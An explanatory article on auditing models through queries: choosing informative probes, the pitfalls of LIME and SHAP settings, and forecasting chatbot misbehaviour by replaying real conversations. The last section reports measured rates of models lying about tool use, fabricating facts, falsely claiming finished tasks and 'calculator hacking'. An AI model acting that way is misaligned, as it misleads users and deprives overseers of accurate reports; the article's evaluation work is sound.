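An auditor may want to know what kind of model she is testing, for example whether its developer trained it on sensitive data. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, studied which sets of queries can answer such questions. They fine-tuned 100 copies of a small Qwen model on questions and answers from Yahoo. For half of the copies, the training mixture included politics and government. They then tried to use the models' answers to distinguish the two halves.

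One experiment compared three sets of queries. The "signal" set came from the politics data, the "orthogonal" set covered topics that none of the models had trained on, and the "uniform" set combined the two. At every budget, signal queries gave the fewest errors and orthogonal queries the most, though orthogonal queries still did better than chance on average. A generic question about sport can reveal something about political training, for instance through laws on sports betting.

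Their theory describes the differences between models as a small number *r* of separate directions. If a share $\rho_\ell$ of the available queries reveals nothing about direction $\ell$, the chance that *m* random queries all miss it is $\rho_\ell^m$. Given enough models with known labels, the chance of doing no better than guessing is therefore at most about

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \rho_\ell^m$$

With a single direction, bringing this below 1% takes 44 queries if 90% of queries are useless, and seven if half are.

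The auditor can find useful queries without knowing the topic in advance. She sends a trial set of queries to models whose category she already knows. She then builds a table with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models, recording in each entry how far apart the two models' answers were. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, identifies the main directions in the table and how strongly each query contributes to them. Helm and colleagues tested this on the politics task, on models with hidden instructions to persuade users, and on systems with access to restricted documents. In all three, the queries the method rated informative separated the models better than those it rated uninformative.

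This approach requires comparable models with known properties, which an outside auditor may have to train herself. The table also records every kind of difference between the models, so a query can be rated highly because it separates them by writing style, even if the auditor wants to learn about their training data.

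## Perturbation probes in LIME and SHAP

Suppose a self-employed woman of 23 is refused a loan and wants to know why. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, each make many altered copies of her application, run the model on them and summarise the outputs as one number per feature. Those numbers depend on how the method alters the application, so two auditors using different settings can give her different reasons for the same refusal.

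### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a text or an image, it works as follows:

1. Split the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make each probe by removing a random selection of components. The number removed also varies at random.
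3. Send the probes and record the system's output, for example the probability it gives to one category.
4. Give each probe *z* a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original input *x*. The proximity kernel is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where σ is the kernel width.
5. Fit a linear model *g* with only a few features, choosing its coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error:

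$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which components the probe kept. The explanation consists of the coefficients of *g*, a surrogate that applies only near *x*.

LIME can reveal faults that test accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The classifier would probably do much worse on posts from other sources.

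### The sampling width

For numerical features, an auditor changes values instead of deleting components, so she has to decide how far to change them. Suppose a system outputs 1 when *x* exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, and she wants to explain its output at *x* = 0. She draws probes from a normal distribution centred on 0 with standard deviation *s*, weights them equally and fits a straight line. With enough probes, the slope of the line approaches

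$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, f(z))}{\mathrm{Var}(z)} = \frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-2/s^2}$$

| Standard deviation of the probes | Share of probes above 2 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.054 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.121 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.088 |

The feature seems irrelevant when the probes are narrow. As they widen, the slope rises until their standard deviation equals the distance to the threshold, then falls. Each slope is correct for the best straight line under its own probe distribution, so the auditor has to choose the width according to what the explanation is for and cannot find it by checking the calculation for errors. An applicant who worries about a small typing mistake in her file needs narrow probes, while one who wants to know what would get her approved needs probes that reach the threshold.

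The proximity kernel also changes the effective width of the probe distribution, because it acts as importance weights on the probes. If the auditor draws probes with a standard deviation of 2 and applies a kernel of width 1.63, she gets a slope of 0.054, the same as if she had drawn them with a standard deviation of 1 and used no kernel.

For tables of numbers, LIME usually also divides each feature into four ranges that each contain a quarter of the training data, and records only whether a probe's value lies in the same range as the original. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that when the audited system is linear, each coefficient is on average proportional to the system's true slope for that feature, so a feature the system ignores gets a coefficient of about zero. However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel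 width.

In one example, the system computes $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and ignores eight other features. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave $x_1$ a coefficient of about 11.4 and $x_2$ one of about −4.1, although the two matter equally. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ disappeared but that of $x_1$ remained.

This can happen because, for a linear system, the coefficient compares the average output for probes inside the original range with the average for probes outside it. Suppose an applicant's income is in the $40,000 to $70,000 range. Probes outside the range have both lower and higher incomes, and at some widths their average income equals that of the probes inside. A score that rises steadily with income then has the same average in both groups, so its coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance on the original features, while LIME's default uses the simplified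 ones, so their exact widths do not apply to the standard software. They also found that the fitted model generally gives the wrong output for the input it is supposed to explain, however many probes the auditor sends.

### Differences between runs

LIME draws its probes at random, so two runs can give different explanations of the same decision. In the threshold example with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 85% of runs with 5,000 probes would include no value above 2 and return a slope of exactly 0. Most of the others would include one such value and return a slope of about 0.0017, six times the long-run slope. With a standard deviation of 1, the slope of 0.054 would have a standard error of less than 0.005.

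Using more probes reduces this kind of instability. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear system converge to fixed values as the number of probes grows. When they explained a linear model of Boston house prices 20 times with 1,000 probes each, the coefficients clustered around the values their theory predicted. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in a LIME explanation. An auditor can check for sampling noise by repeating the run with new random probes.

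Repetition does not reveal a badly chosen width, however. At a kernel width of 0.53, every run with enough probes would assign $x_2$ almost no importance. To detect this problem, an auditor also has to vary the width and report how much the explanation changes.

### How SHAP works

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The features are the members and the model's output is what they earn. If *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the value of a subset *S*, feature *i* receives

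$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in value when feature *i* joins the features in *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. A feature's SHAP value is therefore its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could join. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output for the background distribution.

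To calculate *v*(*S*), the auditor needs the model's output when only the features in *S* are present, but most models require a complete file. So she keeps the applicant's entries for the features in *S* and fills in the rest from a background dataset, such as a list of past applicants. If *S* contains only age, one probe might combine the woman's age of 23 with the income, job and debts of a random past applicant. The average output over many such probes is *v*(*S*).

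With ten features there are 1,024 subsets, so 100 background rows would require about 100,000 probes to explain one decision. A version called Kernel SHAP saves queries by testing only some of the subsets and fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does. Its weights depend only on how many features a probe keeps. With ten features, a probe that keeps one or nine has 70 times the weight of a probe that keeps five. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting yields the Shapley values, which LIME's usual settings do not produce.

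### Which background

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$$

where $w_i$ is the model's weight on the feature and the expectation is its background average. Suppose a model adds one point for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $50,000. If the background consists of all applicants, who earn $40,000 on average, her income gets +10 points. If it consists of approved applicants, who average $70,000, her income gets −20 points. She could read the first explanation as saying that her income helped her and the second as saying that it hurt her, though the model and her file are the same. One compares her with the people who applied, the other with the people who got loans.

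*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that different background datasets define different target values, so a larger sample does not make their results agree. Even the common shortcut of replacing a large background with a few cluster centres can change the target value. Suppose a model computes $x^2$ and the background has two rows, with *x* at −1 and 1. The model's average output on these rows is 1, so an input of 2 gets a SHAP value of 4 − 1 = 3. Replacing both rows with their centre, 0, changes the SHAP value to 4 − 0 = 4.

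*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tables of personal data rarely have a neutral reference point, so replacing absent features with a baseline of zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the explanation. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), on neural networks that model physical systems, recommends reporting the baseline with every explanation. It also gives a reason to avoid some baselines, such as a density of zero, which may be physically inadmissible.

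An auditor can also choose background rows that resemble the case. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) does this for unusual electricity readings, picking the rows by weighted similarity. The explanation then shows how a reading differs from others in similar circumstances. But any feature the case shares with all its neighbours gets little credit. If a loan applicant is compared only with other young, self-employed applicants like them, SHAP cannot show that the model penalises young self-employed people.

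Sampling noise comes on top of this, and it is larger when the background has only a few randomly chosen rows.

### Two ways to fill in absent features

Even auditors who agree on the background data can disagree about how to draw from it. With independent filling, an auditor draws the absent features without regard to those she kept. With conditional filling, she draws them from cases that match the kept features. In symbols, the values of a subset are

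$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

where $\bar S$ contains the absent features. Researchers also call independent filling marginal, interventional or off-manifold, and conditional filling observational or on-manifold.

A model with two features shows the difference. Let $x_1$ be the length of an applicant's credit history and $x_2$ her age, both rescaled to follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. The model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both, so her point is (1, 1).

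| Features kept | Value with independent filling | Value with conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Credit history | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when the auditor keeps only age and fills in credit history. Independent filling gives the average credit history of all applicants, which is 0, while conditional filling gives the average for people of the applicant's age, which is 0.8. Each feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. With independent filling, credit history gets (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and age gets 0, while with conditional filling, credit history gets (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and age gets (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

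Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, which are hard to calculate, so they approximated them by assuming that features are independent. *RelShap* (2026) describes the default Kernel SHAP, which makes this assumption, as the most widely deployed implementation of independent filling. Software for decision trees is harder to classify because its developers have changed the method over time. An auditor who reports "SHAP values" without naming the type of filling leaves out information that readers need.

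### The case for independent filling

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is itself the right definition. Someone who asks why a model gave an output is asking how the inputs affected that output. If the model ignores age, then age had no effect, and an explanation that assigns it an attribution of 0.4 describes the applicants rather than the model.

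Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between a person's real characteristics and the entries in her file. Age affects how long a person's credit history can be, but the model receives the two entries as separate inputs, and the auditor can change one without changing the other. Setting one entry therefore gives no information about the others, so the auditor should draw those from their usual distribution. These absent features keep their relationships with one another, so if income and debt are both absent, both values come from the same background row.

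This describes a change to the applicant's file rather than to her life. If she earned more, her savings might also grow, and both entries would change. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a baseline that follows such causal links between features, so the same word can refer to different probes. An auditor who advises applicants on how to improve their chances would want this causal version, but would need to know how the features affect one another.

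Janzing and colleagues also tested both kinds of filling on linear models, where they defined a feature's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from the average. Independent filling came much closer to this value. The experiment does not settle the dispute, because independent filling calculates exactly that formula for a linear model. Someone who thinks that age's contribution should include its link with credit history would also reject the formula.

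Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to SHAP's claim to be the only method with certain desirable properties. The uniqueness proof applies once someone has chosen how to value a subset of features, and there are many ways to do that. They want a feature the model never uses to get zero credit, a property they call Dummy. Conditional filling violates this property. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and although the model used only three of the ten features, conditional filling also gave credit to the other seven.

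Conditional filling also breaks down when data are sparse. Suppose the applicant's exact age, income and other entries each appear nowhere else in the dataset. Once the auditor keeps any one feature, the only matching row is the applicant's own, so the first feature kept gets all the credit. Every feature is equally likely to come first, so with ten features each gets exactly a tenth of the credit, whatever the model does. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, body mass index and sex received identical credit. An auditor can avoid this by accepting approximate matches, but the results then depend on how close a match has to be.

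Their proposal, Baseline Shapley, replaces absent features with the values from one chosen reference case. It satisfies the Dummy axiom and needs only one probe per subset. Averaging it over many reference cases gives independent filling.

### The case for conditional filling

Filling in features independently produces combinations that rarely or never occur. In the example with credit history and age, the auditor keeps the applicant's age and draws a credit history from all applicants. About 38% of these probes have a credit history outside the range that covers 95% of real people of that age. The model may have had no training data on such combinations, so its output for them could be almost anything.

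*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later revised with Siyu Zhou) shows how this can distort a ranking of features. The paper studies permutation, a related method that shuffles one feature's values among all the cases and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one creates pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

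One simulation generated outcomes from ten features with known weights, then trained random forests and neural networks on 2,000 cases at a time, repeating this 50 times. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When two of them had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked those two above three others with the same true weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% higher. Linear models did not have this problem because they extend the same straight line into regions without data, while a random forest has to fill those regions with averages of distant cases.

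Hooker and Mentch judge a ranking by the process that generated the data. The random forest does respond to the shuffled feature, at least for these strange inputs, but few people who ask for an explanation want to know how a model treats inputs such as pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives such as shuffling a feature only among similar cases and retraining the model without it. Retraining is not possible with black-box access.

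Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues make a broader argument in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). Suppose every real file contains both a person's sex and a title that always matches it. One model uses sex and another uses title, but they treat every real applicant the same way. Independent filling gives all the credit to sex in the first model and to title in the second. This difference comes entirely from probes such as a woman with the title "Mr". Conditional filling splits the credit equally between sex and title for both models.

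They demonstrated the problem by training a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuning it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but with independent filling the SHAP value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. Conditional filling gave similar explanations for both networks. A company could therefore get an explanation that shows no dependence on sex while barely changing how its model treats men and women, even without a system that deliberately treats perturbed inputs differently from real ones.

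In another experiment, they generated 10,000 cases with 20 features so that the correct answer was known. In 99% of the cases, all the features were close to the same number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were close to the opposite number from the rest. A detector learned to identify the outliers perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest values to those features. Independent filling got this wrong for a quarter of outliers when the features contained very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional filling made far fewer mistakes. Independent filling failed because it combines rows near 0 with rows near 1, which creates new outliers among the probes.

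### Choosing by the question

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that neither type of filling is better in general. It recommends independent filling for explaining a particular model and conditional filling for learning about the world from data.

They tested this on two problems. The first used a linear model of loan defaults trained on data from LendingClub, a lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by SHAP value and replaced each in turn with its average. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from independent filling. This was nearly guaranteed, because independent filling ranks a linear model's features by how much this replacement changes the output. Still, the result shows the practical drawback of the other choice, since an applicant who improves a feature that the model ignores will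 gain nothing.

The other problem was to find which of 1,000 genes affected a simulated response to a cancer drug. The researchers had picked 40 genes as the true causes. They trained a model that tends to select one gene from each correlated group and ignore the rest, so it could easily pick the wrong one. Conditional filling spread the credit over the group and recovered more of the true causes. Chen and colleagues got similar results with independent filling on a model that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

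*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between independent and conditional filling a catch-22. Independent filling makes the explanation depend on inputs the model never learned about. Conditional filling requires the auditor to model how all the features relate to one another, and *d* features have 2^*d* subsets to consider. RelShap adds that an estimated distribution can introduce relationships that don't exist in the real data. An outside auditor with no records of real applicants may have no good way to estimate the distribution.

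Kumar and colleagues also show that the values from conditional filling depend on which features the auditor lists. Suppose the file in the example now includes the applicant's year of birth, which carries the same information as her age. The model still uses only credit history, whose value falls from 0.60 to 0.47, while age and year of birth get 0.27 each. Age seems less important on its own (0.27 instead of 0.40), but the two entries together seem more important (0.53). Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different figures because one auditor left out a redundant column. With independent filling, credit history would still get 1 and the others 0.

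### What attributions cannot establish

A positive SHAP value is not a reliable sign that increasing the feature would raise the output, though users often read it as one. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference is unreliable for any method that is complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the background data. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature in a purely additive model gets the value it would get on its own.

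The problem arises even with a single feature, where both types of filling agree. Suppose the feature is evenly distributed between −1 and 1 and the applicant's value is 0.5. Model A outputs *x*, while model B outputs 1 + 3*x* when *x* is negative and 1 − *x* otherwise. Both models output 0.5 for the applicant and 0 on average, so the feature's SHAP value is 0.5 under both. Yet a higher value would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B. The SHAP values match because the background average includes the models' behaviour far from the applicant, which can cancel out differences close to her.

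The theorem extends this to any two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling. Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and applies some rule to decide which of the two the model has. Let the sensitivity be her chance of recognising one behaviour in the worst case, and the specificity her chance of recognising the other. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with 0.5 for each. The proof assumes that the background extends beyond the neighbourhood the user asks about, and that the possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second condition.

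The result concerns the worst case over all models in a class, so some SHAP explanations may still be useful. A user who knows that the model is linear can generally recover its slope from the attribution, but she cannot learn from the attribution that the model is linear.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, since SHAP might still work on ordinary trained models if they were well behaved enough. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could predict which direction of change in a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple slope estimates did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. The SHAP explanations for tabular data averaged over 100 background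 samples and 500 subsets, so an auditor with a limited number of queries could use tens of thousands of them on one explanation and learn little about either question.

The auditor can answer such questions more directly with extra probes. In the example with models A and B, one extra probe at 0.6 returns 0.6 from A and 0.4 from B. Suppose that a system's output can change by at most one percentage point for each 1% change in a feature, and the auditor wants to know whether any increase of up to 5% would move the output by a full point. If one would, five probes at increases of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% are certain to show at least some change. The number of probes needed rises exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time.

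### Deleting words from a prompt

Applied to a language model, LIME deletes words from the prompt and records the change in some measure of the answer, such as the probability of a refusal. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that, with enough probes, this gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees, which are both much simpler than language models. Because LIME varies the number of deleted words at random, many of its probes are fragments that no user would write. Deleting a word such as "not" can also reverse the meaning of what remains.

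The coefficients can be the same even when the system combines words differently. Suppose a chatbot passes a complaint to a manager if it contains both "refund" and "lawyer". If an auditor starts with a complaint that contains both, deletes each word half of the time and weights all probes equally, each word gets a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficients are the same if the chatbot instead passes on any complaint with either word. SHAP also gives each word 0.5 under both rules if it treats an absent word as deleted. If the chatbot answers consistently, the auditor can tell the rules apart by deleting only "refund", which changes the decision under the first rule but not the second.

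### Direct use and proxies

A fairness auditor might ask whether a model uses a protected attribute directly or through a proxy, meaning another feature that carries much of the same information. Many lending laws treat age as a protected attribute, and credit history can act as a proxy for it. The table shows the earlier applicant's SHAP values under three possible models.

| What the model outputs | Independent filling: history, age | Conditional filling: history, age |
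|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 1, 0 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Age | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Independent filling shows which entries the model uses. Conditional filling gives age a substantial value in all three cases, so it can alert the auditor to a proxy but cannot show on its own whether the model also uses age directly. If age gets 0 with independent filling and 0.4 with conditional filling, the model probably relies on something related to age.

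Conditional filling can assign importance to an attribute that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years, using data on 25,535 people. They gave it age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Independent filling gave body mass index a value of zero, while conditional filling gave it a nonzero value because it is related to the model's inputs. An auditor could do the same with race or sex if she has data that links them to the inputs. Chen and colleagues note that she could also look for proxies with a simple correlation analysis.

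Finding a proxy does not prove unlawful discrimination, because credit history, for example, may predict repayment well among people of the same age. A SHAP value of zero with independent filling does not rule out discrimination either, as the fine-tuned census network showed.

The choice of probes follows from what the auditor wants to know:

| Question | Suitable probes |
|---|---|
| Would a different entry for age change this decision? | Copies of the file that differ only in age |
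| How does the output respond to small changes in the file? | LIME with a narrow width, or direct probes close to the original |
| Which entries explain the gap between this applicant and approved applicants? | SHAP with independent filling and approved applicants as the background |
| Which characteristics are associated with the score, even if the model does not use them? | SHAP with conditional filling |
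| Do older applicants get lower scores? | Real applicants of different ages |

The auditor can answer the last question without an explanation method, by comparing average scores across age groups in a sample from the target distribution. The comparison includes the effect of every proxy, even those she has not thought of.

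## Handwritten, adversarial and real prompts for language models

Few chatbot auditors have access to real conversations. Many of the prompts they use instead are designed to make the model misbehave, so the results can differ greatly from the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference at OpenAI for the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The table gives the number of answers per 100,000 that broke OpenAI's content rules. The challenging prompts come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had handled them badly. For the replayed conversations, GPT-5.4 wrote a new final answer to ordinary conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2.

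| Content | Challenging prompts | Replayed conversations | Real use after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The rate of graphic violence is more than a thousand times higher on the challenging prompts than in real use. Violence is also 2.5 times as common as sexual content on the challenging prompts, whereas sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real use. An auditor who used the challenging-prompt scores to decide what to fix first would wrongly start with violence. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes the tests as "deliberately created to be difficult" and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic.

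### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. To forecast the behaviour of an unreleased model *X*, they start from conversations with the model currently in use, *Y*:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with *Y*, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have *X* write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
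4. Have another model grade each answer for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of answers that show it is the forecast, $r(X \to Y)$.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with *X*, and compare the forecast with the real rate, $r(X)$.

They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. Of the 20 categories on the list, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

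Even a developer's own records do not cover all real use. The researchers excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and all traffic from the API and the coding product Codex. The "real" rates come from the same limited traffic, so a forecast that matches them is not evidence about the excluded uses. The same graders were also used for both the forecasts and the real rates, so the two could still agree even if a grader missed half of all harassment.

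### How good the forecasts were

Before a release, developers want to know which problems will get worse. Williams and colleagues studied nine categories of disallowed content across three releases and found 13 cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

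Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. None of the models produced extremist content on these prompts, so the scores were all zero and showed no direction of change. Excluding extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven, but with so few cases the size of replay's advantage is uncertain. When the researchers included smaller changes, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

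Replay also predicts the rates themselves. Williams and colleagues measure the error as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so forecasts of 20 and 5 are both off by a factor of 2 if the real rate is 10. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all the releases and a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and repeating the previous model's rates would probably give a high correlation too.

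The researchers tested replay against exactly that strategy for GPT-5.4, and it did no better overall. These four categories show why, again in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
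| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but wrongly predicted that fabricated facts would halve. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay's forecast was about 21 times too low, while using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 3.2.

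To compare the two strategies over all 20 categories, Williams and colleagues used a score that is lower the less surprising the outcome is under the forecast. If *K* of *N* real answers show the misbehaviour and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\bigr]$$

This rule penalizes an error of a given factor more in a common category than in a rare one. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Its loss on fabricated facts cancelled out its gain on lying about tools, which left calculator hacking as the main reason its average was worse. By the simple ratio, replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay therefore helps most in categories whose rates have changed, but a developer does not know beforehand which rates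 will change.

Replay estimated the real rate more accurately than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. A score such as 6,700 per 100,000 is not a usable forecast by itself, so the researchers used three earlier models to estimate how scores in each category translate into real rates. The resulting forecasts were tolerable for harassment (47.6 against a real rate of 63.4) and poor for non-violent crime (0.7 against 11.4).

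Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay software, registered new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the real outcomes the next day. The tables show the April forecasts, which the researchers made when the model was already in use but before they had seen the results. They later found two mistakes in the baselines. One was a typing error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made repeating old rates look worse than it was. After the corrections, the advantage over challenging prompts was only just statistically significant, and the researchers do not count it as a confirmed prediction.

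The automated search for unlisted problems, run later on replayed conversations, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is a single test of the search, because calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

### Errors from the prompts and errors from the environment

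A replay forecast can fail because people send the new model different prompts, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to real rate then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

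The first factor on the right compares two rates for the same model and software, where only the prompts differ. The second compares the rate in the replay with the rate in real use, for the same model and kind of prompts. A forecast can be right by luck if the two factors cancel, for example if one is 2 and the other is one half.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If the replay had reproduced it perfectly, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly blame their software, which generated answers differently from the system that serves users. Tools also make replay difficult, because a web search today does not return what it returned in March. Representative prompts are therefore not enough for an auditor. The general error formula compares two sets of inputs to the same system, but here the system that answered the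 probes differed slightly from the one people were using.

The prompts may have mattered less partly because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were consecutive models in the same product. A new tool or a news event could change people's prompts much more. While a single model was in use, its misbehaviour rates still drifted from week to week, and in the median category this drift was larger than the change between models. OpenAI also altered its hidden instructions to the models during those weeks, so changes in users' prompts may not be the only cause of the drift. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

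By July 2026 OpenAI was using replay in its release reports. To forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, it compared a replay using Sol with the same kind of replay using GPT-5.5. If the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out. OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. The median error from the environment had fallen to a factor of 1.2. OpenAI had changed its software so much that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, which makes the method much less persuasive.

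Agents that write code are harder to replay, because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and online services. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the auditor is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real record and an imitation, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitator could consult the original tool results, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of online services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast from internal Codex traffic as well as the usual tests with challenging prompts.

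### Public conversations as a substitute

Outsiders cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can download WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations. Its creators collected them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting misbehavior rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they replayed recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

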